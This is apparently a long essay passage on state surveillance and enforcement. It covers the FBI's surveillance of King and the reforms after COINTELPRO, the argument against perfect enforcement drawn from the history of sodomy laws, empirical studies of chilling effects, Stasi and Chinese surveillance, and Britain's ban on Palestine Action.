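More surveillance would have made little difference to the outcome for King, since agents could already listen to him at home, at work and in hotels. The Bureau lacked power over Congress, the press and the voters, but it might have gained more power in an emergency. At one point it had a list of at least 26,000 people to detain, separate from the reserve list that included King. The full investigation of King was just starting when the Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962. If war had followed, officials who saw him as a tool of the Communists could have argued for detaining him. A government that thought catastrophe was possible at any time could make the same argument every year.

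### Burglars, guidelines and a secret court

COINTELPRO was exposed by a burglary rather than by ordinary oversight. In March 1971 eight antiwar activists calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a Bureau office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent files to newspapers. Hoover ended the programmes the following month, officially "for security reasons". The Senate committee later found that the programmes had been even more extensive than the stolen files suggested (HeinOnline, 2026), while the FBI dismissed the committee's findings as "editorialized". The Bureau never caught the burglars, several of whom identified themselves in 2014. With better enforcement, it might have caught them before they sent the files.

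Several reforms followed:

- **Guidelines.** In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi required agents to have specific facts suggesting violence and a federal crime before they opened a full domestic security investigation. The number of such investigations fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to fewer than 700 in the autumn of 1976.
- **Oversight.** The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so in 1977. Congress also limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. Hoover had served for 48 years.
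- **Warrants.** The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a secret court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Judges may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities the First Amendment protects.

An early draft of Levi's guidelines would have let the attorney general authorise "preventive action" when violence was a substantial possibility and prosecution was impracticable. The Justice Department dropped that provision.

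Under the 1978 law, the government would have had to show a judge probable cause that King was acting for a foreign power before tapping his telephone on those grounds. The Atlanta office's findings would have made that difficult. But the court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side, so it depends on officials to report evidence against their own case. In 1963 Sullivan's division reversed its own findings of this kind to please the FBI's director. Levi's guidelines were also easier to undo than a law, and later attorneys general loosened them, especially after the attacks of September 2001.

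### The 2025 release and the sealed recordings

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the release of government records on King's assassination. On 21 July the government published 243,496 pages, according to AARC's *July 21, 2025 Release* (2025). The National Archives (2025) lists them as the FBI's files on the murder investigation, along with some CIA records. PBS's *Trump administration releases FBI records on MLK Jr. despite his family's opposition* (2025) mistakenly described the pages as surveillance records that had been under court seal since 1977.

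David Garrow, a Pulitzer Prize-winning biographer of King, called the release "nothing earth-shattering" in UATL's *We combed through the FBI's King files. Here's what we know* (2025). The records of the House committee that investigated King's murder may be more revealing. The committee found a "likelihood of conspiracy" in 1979, but tens of thousands of pages of its evidence were still sealed in November 2026, according to The Indypendent's *Calls Grow for Releasing Sealed Congressional Records That Could Shed More Light* (2026).

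The surveillance tapes and transcripts are a separate collection. In 1977 a federal judge ordered the FBI to hand them to the National Archives, which had to keep them sealed for 50 years. The Trump administration asked a court to open them early, and the SCLC objected. According to the New Journal and Guide, the court refused on 18 November 2025, so the seal is still due to expire on 31 January 2027.

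Historians disagree about how far to trust what the FBI wrote about King's private life. In 2019 Garrow published an article based partly on FBI summaries, one of which alleged that King had looked on while another minister raped a woman. Other historians objected that the officials who wrote the summaries were trying to destroy him. The FBI's sealed recordings, if they survive, might settle whether the summary was accurate. King's family opposes their release, and the Archives may still be able to withhold them after the seal expires, according to JFK Facts' *The Challenge of Declassifying MLK Assassination Records*.

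## Laws against homosexuality and the argument against perfect enforcement

When the FBI began bugging King's hotel rooms in January 1964, sex between men was a crime in every American state except Illinois. Police rarely caught couples in their own homes, and some writers on surveillance think this failure made later changes in the law possible. They warn against perfect enforcement, in which the authorities detect and punish every breach of the law or make breaches impossible.

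### Marlinspike's example of Minnesota

In *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (June 2013), Moxie Marlinspike, an American cryptographer who later created the messaging app Signal, argued against perfect enforcement of the law. He pointed out that Minnesota had just legalised same-sex marriage, although its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. He asked readers to imagine that the police had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s. Nobody in the state would have seen a same-sex relationship, so he doubted that Minnesotans could have come to approve of same-sex marriage.

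He did not think free speech would have solved this problem. He argued that people's experience shapes what they want, and that hearing about another way of living changes them much less than living that way. His argument is close to Mill's case for experiments in living, but it also covers illegal experiments.

In *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018), the security technologist Bruce Schneier writes that people saw gay relationships first as immoral and illegal, then as somewhat moral and tolerated, and finally as moral and legal. He says that public activity eventually defeated the prejudice, but that gay people first needed privacy to experiment, find one another and organise. He thinks attitudes to marijuana are going through the same stages. He also suggests that Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, might still be in force if the police had had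 modern surveillance.

Homosexuality is a better example for the argument against perfect enforcement than alcohol or marijuana, because sodomy laws in America are older than the United States. By contrast, most adults who voted to end Prohibition could remember drinking legally, and Americans could smoke marijuana legally until states began to ban it in the 1910s.

Minnesota's history fits the argument only in part. Its sodomy law punished acts, with up to a year in prison, a $3,000 fine or both, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2021*. It also covered oral and anal sex between men and women, and the American Civil Liberties Union said in 2000 that police had recently charged a straight man under it. In May 1970 two Minnesota men, Jack Baker and Michael McConnell, applied for a marriage licence. They lost their case in the state's supreme court, but nobody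 prosecuted them for sodomy. Allan Spear, a state senator, announced in 1974 that he was gay, and he later led the passage of a 1993 law against discrimination.

Even without surveillance, officials could suspect that these men were breaking the law. The men were safe because officials chose not to act. Better surveillance would therefore have threatened them only if officials had also become more willing, or obliged, to act on it.

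Open litigation ended the Minnesota law. A civil liberties group had sought its repeal for 20 years before a judge ruled in the group's favour, as Louwagie reported in *Hennepin County Judge Finds Sodomy Law Unconstitutional* (2001). The state did not appeal, but legislators did not repeal the defunct statute until 2023.

### Homosexuality as a threat to national security

In 1950 a Senate committee concluded that homosexuals were unfit for government jobs, partly because foreign agents could blackmail them. Its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. President Dwight Eisenhower's order of April 1953 made "sexual perversion" a ground for dismissing federal employees, and thousands lost their jobs.

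The fear of blackmail had some basis. In the mid-1950s Soviet agents in Moscow photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy, having sex with men, and used the pictures to make him spy for them until 1962. But the pictures gave them power over Vassall because he could have lost his job and gone to prison if they were exposed, so the laws and employment bans created much of the danger that officials cited to justify them.

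Local police mostly targeted places where gay people met. They raided bars, and plain-clothes officers struck up conversations with men in parks and arrested those who propositioned them. Newspapers often printed the names of the people arrested. Sex at home was much safer. Dale Carpenter, in *The Unknown Past of Lawrence v. Texas* (2004), found that Texas almost never enforced its sodomy law against sex in the home. He concludes that the law was meant to express disdain for the people thought to practise sodomy. Surveillance of homes would have endangered people whom the raids never reached.

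### What depended on undetected lawbreaking

In 1950 Harry Hay and a few friends in Los Angeles founded the Mattachine Society, one of the first lasting gay organisations in the United States. The society needed secrecy to form, so Hay, a Communist, divided it into cells so that no member could betray many others. In 1952 police arrested one of the founders, Dale Jennings, for allegedly soliciting an undercover officer. Jennings told the jury he was homosexual but denied the charge. The jury could not agree, the city dropped the case, and the publicity from his openness brought the society many new members.

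Undetected lawbreakers also made better research possible. Psychiatrists commonly regarded homosexuality as an illness, but they had mostly studied patients and prisoners. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared 30 gay men with 30 straight men of similar age, intelligence and education. None of the 60 men was in treatment, and the Mattachine Society helped her find the gay men. Experts who studied the men's inkblot test results could not tell which men were gay and judged the two groups equally well adjusted. Hooker published her findings in 1957, and in 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder.

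Gay sex was punishable by a long prison sentence in California, so if enforcement had been perfect, Hooker would have found few sexually active gay men outside prison. Her study is probably the best evidence for Marlinspike's argument, because men who were breaking the law supplied facts that helped to discredit it.

In Britain, John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, chaired a government committee on homosexual offences and prostitution. Three gay men gave evidence to it. One, the journalist Peter Wildeblood, had already been to prison. The other two, a museum director and an eye surgeon, could have lost their careers and testified under assumed names.

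### What depended on open argument

The Wolfenden Report of September 1957 recommended legalising private sex between consenting men aged 21 or over, saying that some private morality was "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, an English judge, objected in 1959 that a shared morality holds society together, so a government may suppress vice for the same reason it suppresses subversion. Marcus Aurelius had a similar fear about Christianity. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967, after ten years of public campaigning.

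American lawyers reached a similar conclusion around the same time. In 1955 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, debated whether to drop private consensual sodomy from its model criminal code. Learned Hand, whose formula the Supreme Court had used against the Communists, told the meeting that an unenforced criminal law was much worse than no law. Illinois adopted the proposal in 1961 in a general revision of its criminal code, with little public argument about homosexuality, and other states followed. The number of states with such laws fell from 25 in 1986 to 13 in 2003, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003).

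Gay writers also needed the right to publish. Several Mattachine members helped found *ONE*, a magazine for homosexuals, in 1953. The Los Angeles postmaster, Otto Olesen, refused to deliver the October 1954 issue, calling it obscene. It contained a mild love story about two women, a satirical poem and an advertisement for a Swiss magazine. Two lower courts agreed with Olesen, but the Supreme Court reversed them in *ONE, Inc. v. Olesen* (1958), in a brief ruling issued without hearing argument. The ruling gave the magazine a legal protection that the abolitionists' mail had lacked in 1835.

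Privacy could also slow reform. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, told one of his clerks that he had never known a homosexual. The clerk was gay and had not told him. Powell said in 1990 that he had probably made a mistake.

In *Lawrence v. Texas* the Court overruled that decision. In September 1998, sheriff's deputies answering a report of an armed man entered John Lawrence's flat in Houston and arrested him and Tyron Garner for having sex. Carpenter interviewed most of the people involved, though not the two defendants, and concluded tentatively that the deputies probably never saw them having sex. If he is right, the decisive case depended on an arrest, and on a judge's clerk and an activist bartender who helped bring it to lawyers' attention, but not on any lawbreaking the police had witnessed.

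Decriminalisation might have come even under perfect enforcement. France dropped sodomy from its criminal code in 1791 without any gay movement, and people can accept arguments about privacy or blackmail without having met a happy gay couple. It is much harder to imagine voters and legislators approving same-sex marriage if they had never known such a couple. Minnesotans could have looked to places with different laws, unless one authority had enforced the same law everywhere.

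### Why Custers thinks the law needs some disobedience

In *The right to break the law*, the Dutch legal scholar Bart Custers (2023) compares legal change to evolution. In nature, mutations produce variation, and the best-adapted variants tend to survive. In law, the variation comes from people who break rules and from officials who decline to enforce them. Legislators and judges can then see how the alternatives work and keep, change or abolish the rule. For instance, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and many later repealed them.

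Custers worries most about technology that makes disobedience impossible, such as software that stops drones from flying near airports. He wants police officers and judges to be able to make exceptions, and suggests that officers should have to explain the exceptions they make. He does not want to give citizens a right to break the law, which he considers a contradiction.

Custers admits that most breaches of the law, like most mutations, do no good, and that the rules that survive are those that fit prevailing values, which may not be the best ones. In Texas, according to Carpenter, the sodomy law applied to both men and women until 1973, when legislators revised the criminal code. They legalised adultery, and oral and anal sex between men and women, but kept the ban for men with men and extended it to women with women. The change brought the law closer to the prevailing values and habits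 of most Texans but made it more unjust to the rest. In 1975 an attempt to repeal it failed in the state house by 117 votes to 14.

Limited staff and attention have always prevented governments from enforcing every law. Noam Kolt argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents, programs that can pursue complex goals with little supervision, could remove this limit. He thinks people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before they could take their case to court. The companies or governments that controlled the agents could also choose which laws to enforce and against whom. William Fallon argues in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, gives no protection against technology that detects only illegal conduct, as American courts currently read it.

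The Lawrence case suggests that Kolt's concern about access to courts applies more to prevention than to punishment. An arrest gave Lawrence and Garner a chance to challenge the law, and American courts are often reluctant to rule on a law that nobody enforces. A government that punished every breach would create many such chances. But if hotel booking systems had refused to give two men a room with one bed, there would have been no arrest and no criminal trial in which to contest the rule.

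### Ulysses Grant's reply

In his March 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than "their stringent execution". If he was right, lax enforcement protects bad laws, because it spares most people their effects.

The history of gay rights gives him some support. Britain's government set up the Wolfenden committee in 1954 after the widely reported trial of Wildeblood, Lord Montagu and another man had made many people uneasy about the law. The US Army's map service dismissed the astronomer Frank Kameny in 1957. With little left to hide, he spent decades fighting the ban on homosexuals in federal employment, which the government dropped for most civilian jobs in 1975. In June 1969 a police raid on the Stonewall Inn, a gay bar in New York, set off several nights of rioting. The historian John D'Emilio counted about 50 gay organisations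 in the United States before the raid and more than 800 by the end of 1973.

Grant's remedy works best when a law burdens the majority. The researcher Alfred Kinsey estimated in 1948 that about 95 per cent of American men had broken some law on sex. His sample was unrepresentative, but even if the true figure was much lower, strict enforcement of all these laws would have jailed a large part of the electorate. Minnesota's legislators would probably have repealed a sodomy law that put married couples in prison. But the Texas law of 1973 did not apply to straight couples, so most voters had no personal reason to object.

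Perfect enforcement might also produce little outrage because it would punish few people. Raids and trials made news because gay people kept taking risks. If they had known that the police would catch them, most would have stopped, and the law would have ruined their lives with few arrests for newspapers to report.

### Abuse and selective enforcement

Tolerating lawbreaking can also protect people who hurt others. *The Future of Sodomy* quotes the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy on men's sexual abuse of women. He argues that pursuing abusers more aggressively also means wrongly punishing more innocent men, and that reducing those errors leaves more abuse unpunished.

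Stricter enforcement of existing assault laws was moral progress in the case of domestic violence. For much of the twentieth century, American police often treated such violence as a private matter. In Torrington, Connecticut, officers repeatedly failed to act on Tracey Thurman's complaints about her violent husband, who stabbed her many times in June 1983. A jury later awarded her $2.3 million, and Connecticut began to require arrests in such cases.

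Lax enforcement didn't fully protect gay people, because sodomy laws that were seldom enforced still gave officials a reason to treat them as criminals. The Nation's *We Colonials* says that the laws helped to justify keeping gay people out of the military, dismissing teachers and taking children away from their parents. A gay man who was robbed or blackmailed might also be afraid to tell the police.

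Selective enforcement tends to fall on people with the least power. Men who could not take a partner home ran a greater risk of arrest in a park. In the Lawrence case, deputies could have left without making an arrest, but they took both men to jail for an offence that carried only a fine. Carpenter suggests they may have done so because they were offended by pornography in the flat or by a gay man challenging them. This is a problem for Custers's proposal, because an officer who is free to ignore an outdated law is also free to use it against someone he dislikes.

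Machines that enforced the law equally against everyone would remove that injustice, but Ben Wizner, an ACLU lawyer who defends the argument against perfect enforcement, doubts that surveillance would remove bias in practice. Marlinspike thinks surveillance could make selective punishment easier. He says American federal law includes so many offences that nearly everyone has committed one, so officials with complete records could find a charge against anyone they chose.

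### Private conduct and mass killing

Klaus Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, warns that if machines always made people obey the law, people would gradually lose the ability to judge whether a law is right. Yet he accepts that it would be hard to object to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car. It is even harder to object to preventing mass murder. People could learn from gay neighbours that same-sex relationships did no harm, but nobody needs to see an engineered plague to decide whether to allow one. Custers says that a society should choose which rules require unconditional obedience, and a ban on killing millions of people is an obvious candidate.

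This reply justifies strict enforcement of that one ban. But finding a hidden laboratory may require watching private homes, which would also reveal many other offences. Limiting the use of this information to "national security" would not have protected the federal employees of 1953, since their employers sincerely believed that homosexuality threatened it. A rule that let officials act only on evidence of weapons would have protected them, as long as officials obeyed it.

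## What surveillance does to reading, thinking and protest

A rule that lets officials act only on evidence of weapons limits how they use the information they collect, but it does not help people who change their behaviour because they know officials are collecting it. A chilling effect is the lawful reading, speech or association that people give up because they fear surveillance or punishment. American judges have doubted this effect for decades and researchers have found it hard to measure, though critics of strong surveillance often treat it as obvious.

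### Richards's theory of intellectual privacy

Mill defended people who already had an opinion and wanted to argue for it. *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), by the American law professor Neil Richards, is also concerned with how people form opinions. It starts with freedom of thought and extends protection to private spaces, reading and confidential conversation. People usually develop an unusual view gradually, by reading, thinking and talking to a friend who will not repeat what they say. If they expect a stranger to record these first attempts, they may stop before they have a view worth defending. The ideas that monitoring can suppress in this way are harder to identify than banned books, because nobody ever hears about them.

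Intellectual privacy is protection from monitoring during these early stages. In a later article, *The Dangers of Surveillance*, Richards (2013) separates a moral claim from a factual one. The moral claim is that free citizens should be able to make up their own minds, so that ideas about truth and value come from the bottom up. The factual claim is that surveillance "inclines us to the mainstream and the boring". He also warns that watchers gain the power to blackmail people or prosecute them selectively, as the FBI's treatment of King showed. But he accepts that surveillance can protect people from crime and terrorism, and objects mainly when it is secret or total.

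His factual claim could mean any of three things:

- People avoid some searches and reading.
- People hold fewer unorthodox views.
- Societies change their morals more slowly.

Researchers have measured changes in what people look up under surveillance and whether they voice unpopular views, but seldom whether they stop holding those views. The effect of surveillance on the pace of moral change is an inference.

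### Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from large internet companies.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the June 2013 news of NSA surveillance as a natural experiment. He took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on an American government list for monitoring social media, and added up their views for each of the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. The monthly average fell 19 per cent, from about 2.78 million before the news to 2.25 million after it. He then fitted separate trend lines to the two periods and found a sudden drop of about 995,000 views, more than 30 per cent of the total for May 2013, but no significant change in the trend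 afterwards.

The article on Hamas, the Palestinian militant group, had about 929,000 views in November 2012 and 1.22 million in July 2014, both times when Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza. In the other months it averaged about 72,000. When Penney removed that article, the sudden drop shrank to just under 25 per cent, but a lasting effect appeared. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

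Leaving out the Hamas article is defensible, since we can learn little about fear of the NSA from a war in Gaza. But July 2014 was the second-last month of the study, so the choice strongly affected the later trend. Penney reports both versions. The sudden drop appears in each, but the evidence for a lasting chill depends on leaving that article out.

Total English Wikipedia traffic also fell by 15 per cent that June, so surveillance might account for only about 10 percentage points of the drop. Penney tried to isolate the effect by comparing traffic to 30 of the more sensitive terrorism articles with traffic to articles on domestic security agencies. After he removed outliers, traffic fell by 26 per cent for the terrorism articles and 19 per cent for the agency articles. The fall for the agency articles was not statistically significant, but it may still have been real. A further correction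 for the similarity between consecutive months' traffic widened the gap, with falls of 25 and 7 per cent respectively. Traffic to articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, fell by only 2 per cent.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had led people to read about terrorism, and some of the later fall in views may have been fading interest rather than a response to surveillance. The study also covered only one earlier summer, which is too little to show much about seasonal changes. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) more cautiously says that the revelations "coincided" with a drop in views. The data are counts of page views, not people, and cannot show whether a reader gave up on a subject or looked it up elsewhere.

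Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of the 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He took this as a sign of a potential chill because it was higher than their other ratings of the topics. But it is below the middle of the scale, so the average respondent still leaned slightly towards reading about a topic rather than avoiding it.

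The NSA had been running PRISM since 2007, but the public only learned about it in June 2013, so the study measures the effect of publicity. A programme that stayed secret might not deter anyone from reading or protesting, but voters would also be unable to object to it.

Secrecy also makes surveillance hard to challenge in court. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's surveillance of political groups, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough of an injury. In 2013 it rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance as too speculative because the plaintiffs could not prove the agency was watching them. *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2018) presented his Wikipedia study as evidence when Wikipedia's parent organisation sued the NSA. An appeals court ended that case in 2021 because continuing it would have exposed state secrets.

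### Searches on Google

The campaigner Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker had already studied Google searches in 11 countries before and after June 2013. Volunteers and paid raters scored 282 search terms for sensitivity, and Marthews and Tucker compared the sensitive terms with popular ones. Penney gives their main result as a 5 per cent fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. In the United States, the fall was mostly in terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. In other countries, people also searched less for embarrassing personal subjects.

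Google publishes only the relative popularity of search terms, so this study could not follow individuals either. Some people may have switched to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users and whose traffic jumped that summer. Together, the two studies make it likely that some people avoided some subjects after the revelations, though the effect was modest and most people carried on as before.

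### Keeping quiet and changing one's mind

In October 2013 PEN, a writers' organisation, surveyed about 520 of its American members. Sixteen per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking on a subject because of surveillance, and 24 per cent said they had avoided certain subjects on the phone or in email. The answers are self-reported, the respondents chose to take part, and PEN campaigns on the issue. But writers matter to Richards's theory because other people get ideas from them.

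The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested a similar effect in an experiment published in 2016. She reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. Among participants who thought most people disagreed with them, those who had been reminded were less willing to comment, mainly if they considered surveillance justified. If this result holds more widely, monitoring may silence committed opponents less than people who trust the government but doubt one of its policies.

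Stoycheff measured what people were willing to say, and the evidence that surveillance changes what they believe is much weaker. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that, years after reunification, East Germans were more likely than West Germans to favour a large role for the state. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. A regime can therefore shape people's values for a long time, but East Germany also controlled schools and newspapers, and the study does not isolate the effect of surveillance.

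### When a machine does the watching

In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner argued that collecting data by computer does not invade privacy, because a computer is not sentient and its first sorting keeps most of the data from ever reaching an intelligence officer. Richards quotes this as an argument that privacy advocates need to answer. It has some force against the fear of embarrassment, but people who expect a computer to flag them have the same reason to be cautious as people who expect a policeman to report them.

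People may mind being monitored by a machine more than by a person. The psychologists Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek ran four experiments with nearly 1,200 participants, published in 2024. In one, people thought up ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI system supposedly monitored them and told them to try harder. More than 30 per cent of those under AI monitoring criticised it, compared with about 7 per cent of those with a human monitor. In another, people under AI monitoring produced fewer ideas. Participants resisted less when they believed the system was meant to give them feedback rather than judge them. Thinking up ideas for a theme park is very different from thinking about politics, though, and producing fewer ideas out of annoyance does not mean that someone's thinking has become more conventional.

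Evidence about government monitoring with AI is more recent and less controlled. In October 2025 three American trade unions sued over a government programme that used AI and other tools to search visa holders' social media posts for disfavoured opinions. They said that many members who knew of the programme had deleted posts or stopped posting. As plaintiffs, the unions had an interest in showing that it deterred speech, but their members also had reason to be afraid, because the government had been trying to deport people for their political speech.

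Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare six AI systems, including American number-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They found many of the same features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies, such as the use of administrative records for policing and human checks that users ignored, although they had expected these features to vary greatly between the two. Their evidence comes from documents about how governments built and ran the systems, so it shows what officials could do with them but not how many people now read or say less.

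### From less reading to slower moral change

The Next Web (2016) quotes Penney's conclusion that if surveillance deters people from looking things up, they will be less informed and democratic deliberation will be weaker. This is plausible, but his study did not measure either result.

A small effect could grow between private reading and public argument. Suppose 1,000 people read about an unpopular moral idea, one in ten of them discusses it with friends, and one in ten of those eventually defends it in public, giving the idea ten advocates. If surveillance discourages a quarter of the people at each of the three stages, 750 read about it, about 56 discuss it and about four defend it, a 58 per cent reduction in advocates.

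The calculation assumes that surveillance discourages future advocates as easily as everyone else. If the ten advocates are the most stubborn people in the group, all ten may carry on. Even then, fewer people might dare to read what they wrote. None of the studies followed people from their first reading to public advocacy, so nobody knows which result is closer to the truth.

### Stasi informers and trust after reunification

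Historical records can show longer-term effects. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, or roughly one informer for every 90 people. In a 2021 study, the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch examined whether places with more informers fared worse after the regime fell.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that already had more discontent, so a simple comparison of counties would be misleading. The economists therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between East German districts. Each district had its own Stasi headquarters, and some recruited more heavily than others, so two similar counties could have different numbers of informers. The economists combined the Stasi's records from the 1980s with a long-running survey of German households, which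 began interviewing East Germans in 1990.

People from the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and public institutions less, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The method makes it less likely that earlier differences between the counties explain these results, but neighbouring districts may also have differed in other policies. From 1992 people could read their own Stasi files, and some discovered that a friend or colleague had informed on them, which may have caused part of the distrust.

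Less trust would probably slow moral change, because reformers need to confide in people before they can organise. But the study measured trust and income, not new moral ideas. Its results may also apply poorly to surveillance by camera and computer, which does not require one neighbour in 90 to inform on the others.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In a 2023 paper, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether surveillance technology reduces protest. They matched more than 9,000 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of about 3 million government purchases. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

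The economists then used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Conditions such as rain affect how likely people are to protest, and officials can't control them. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets produced less unrest in places that had previously bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more new software, including for private customers, so unrest indirectly funded better surveillance tools.

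This study comes closest to testing whether AI surveillance can suppress protest, and it seems that it can. Its main weakness is that it counts unrest through news reports, and officials who buy cameras may also become better at keeping protests out of the news. Many Chinese protests concern unpaid wages or seized land, and the study does not separate these from protests for moral or political reform. It also does not show whether people who stay at home have changed their minds or are waiting for a safer time.

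### Why protest grew in East Germany in 1989

Many East Germans had been waiting to protest. In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, in a country of more than 16 million. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

The Stasi was still watching the opposition. Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, who led two of the new political parties, had both been informers. But the regime had lost its ability to frighten people. Soviet troops had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made clear that he would not send troops to save the regime. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West. Those who stayed could see that the government was in trouble.

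The economist Timur Kuran attributes the speed of the change to the gap between what people believed and what they admitted. Someone who hates the regime may join a crowd of 10,000 but not one of 100. When a few brave people march and go unpunished, slightly more cautious people join them, and the larger crowd makes it safe for others. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann added that each Monday march in Leipzig gave people new information about how many others shared their discontent. Churches helped by providing places to meet where the state was reluctant to intervene. West German television spread the news, although a 2011 study by Holger Kern found that protest did not spread faster in areas that could receive the broadcasts.

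On 9 October thousands of police and soldiers were ready in Leipzig, but no clear order to use force came from Berlin, and local commanders pulled back. More surveillance would not have led to that order, but facial recognition might have changed the preceding weeks if officials had used it to identify and quickly punish everyone in the first crowds of a few thousand. Kuran's process depends on early marchers escaping punishment, and without them the 70,000 might never have learned how many they were.

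Surveillance can also provoke resistance. In a 2022 study of communist Poland, Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski found that towns with more secret police officers had more protests, though less sabotage. They used the placement of priests who spied for the police to argue that surveillance had caused the difference. They concluded that it made people angry and gave them a reason to show their views publicly. The Polish regime could not automatically punish every opponent it identified.

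East Germany is therefore weak evidence that people under surveillance stop holding unorthodox views. It is better evidence that surveillance slows change, because the regime had prevented mass protest for 36 years.

### Simon on the benefits of being seen

William Simon, an American law professor, argues in Boston Review that privacy advocates exaggerate the dangers of surveillance. He accuses them of condemning ordinary technology because it resembles something in a totalitarian state, of treating all social pressure as sinister, and of assuming that every small step leads to disaster. He says they struggle to find examples of serious harm from government surveillance and talk about chilling effects instead. He names Richards among the writers who make the watcher's power sound vaguely menacing.

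Simon prefers the writer Jane Jacobs's picture of a lively city, in which "eyes on the street" make people feel safe enough to try new things. He thinks surveillance might have a similar "warming effect" by protecting people who would otherwise be afraid to speak. Elijah Lovejoy and the civil rights workers whom the Klan murdered needed that protection. A government that reliably identified their attackers, and wanted to punish them, would have made dissent safer. But Simon does not measure the warming effect, so his evidence for it is no better than the evidence he criticises.

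As Simon describes them, Jacobs's neighbours also differ from a security agency because they intervene against danger but don't judge conduct that harms nobody. Security officials have often judged such conduct, for example when the federal government dismissed employees for homosexuality. Simon's complaint about the lack of examples fits recent data collection better than it fits the FBI's attempts to break up marriages and get people fired.

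Simon's best argument is that surveillance can be fairer than police stops based on suspicion, which tend to burden minorities. A camera that records every driver spreads the burden widely, and voters are more likely to object to abuse that could affect them all. Prisoners have asked for more cameras because recordings restrain violent guards. Simon adds that officials can publish the rules a computer follows, unlike a policeman's unconscious prejudices. He goes too far in saying that such systems have no bias. Sania and colleagues found systems that encoded protected traits and so singled out vulnerable groups. Programs that learn from data also often follow no rules that anyone could write down.

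Publishing the rules is also much harder for an agency trying to prevent a catastrophe than for one that fines drivers. A driver who knows how a traffic camera works will stop at the red light, which is what the government wants. But if people know which searches and purchases attract attention, someone planning to release a pathogen will avoid them, and innocent readers may too.

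## Terrorism and emergency powers used against activists

Counter-terrorism laws let governments act before an attack happens, so they are the closest existing model for powers meant to prevent a catastrophe. In July 2025 the British government used such a law to ban Palestine Action, a protest group that had wrecked equipment in arms factories and damaged military aircraft but killed nobody. France and the United States have also used counter-terrorism powers against activists.

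### How Britain defines terrorism and bans groups

Huda Ammori and Richard Barnard founded Palestine Action in 2020 to shut down companies that arm Israel, especially the British sites of the Israeli weapons maker Elbit Systems. Its members trespassed, sprayed red paint and broke machinery.

The Terrorism Act 2000 covers acts and threats that are meant both to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause and to influence the government or intimidate part of the public. The act must also be serious, but "serious damage to property" qualifies, as does serious violence against a person. Activists who wreck a factory to change foreign policy can therefore commit terrorism under the Act without attacking anyone.

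If the home secretary, the minister in charge of policing, believes that an organisation commits, prepares for or promotes terrorism, she may proscribe (ban) it with Parliament's approval. People who took no part in any attack can then be prosecuted. As the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) explains, anyone who belongs to the group, invites support for it or arranges a meeting to support it faces up to 14 years in prison. So does anyone who voices support for the group and is reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it. Displaying something that suggests support carries up to six months. Holding up a sign that reads "I support Palestine Action" is a crime, though people may still say that Elbit's factories should close.

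### The government's case for the ban

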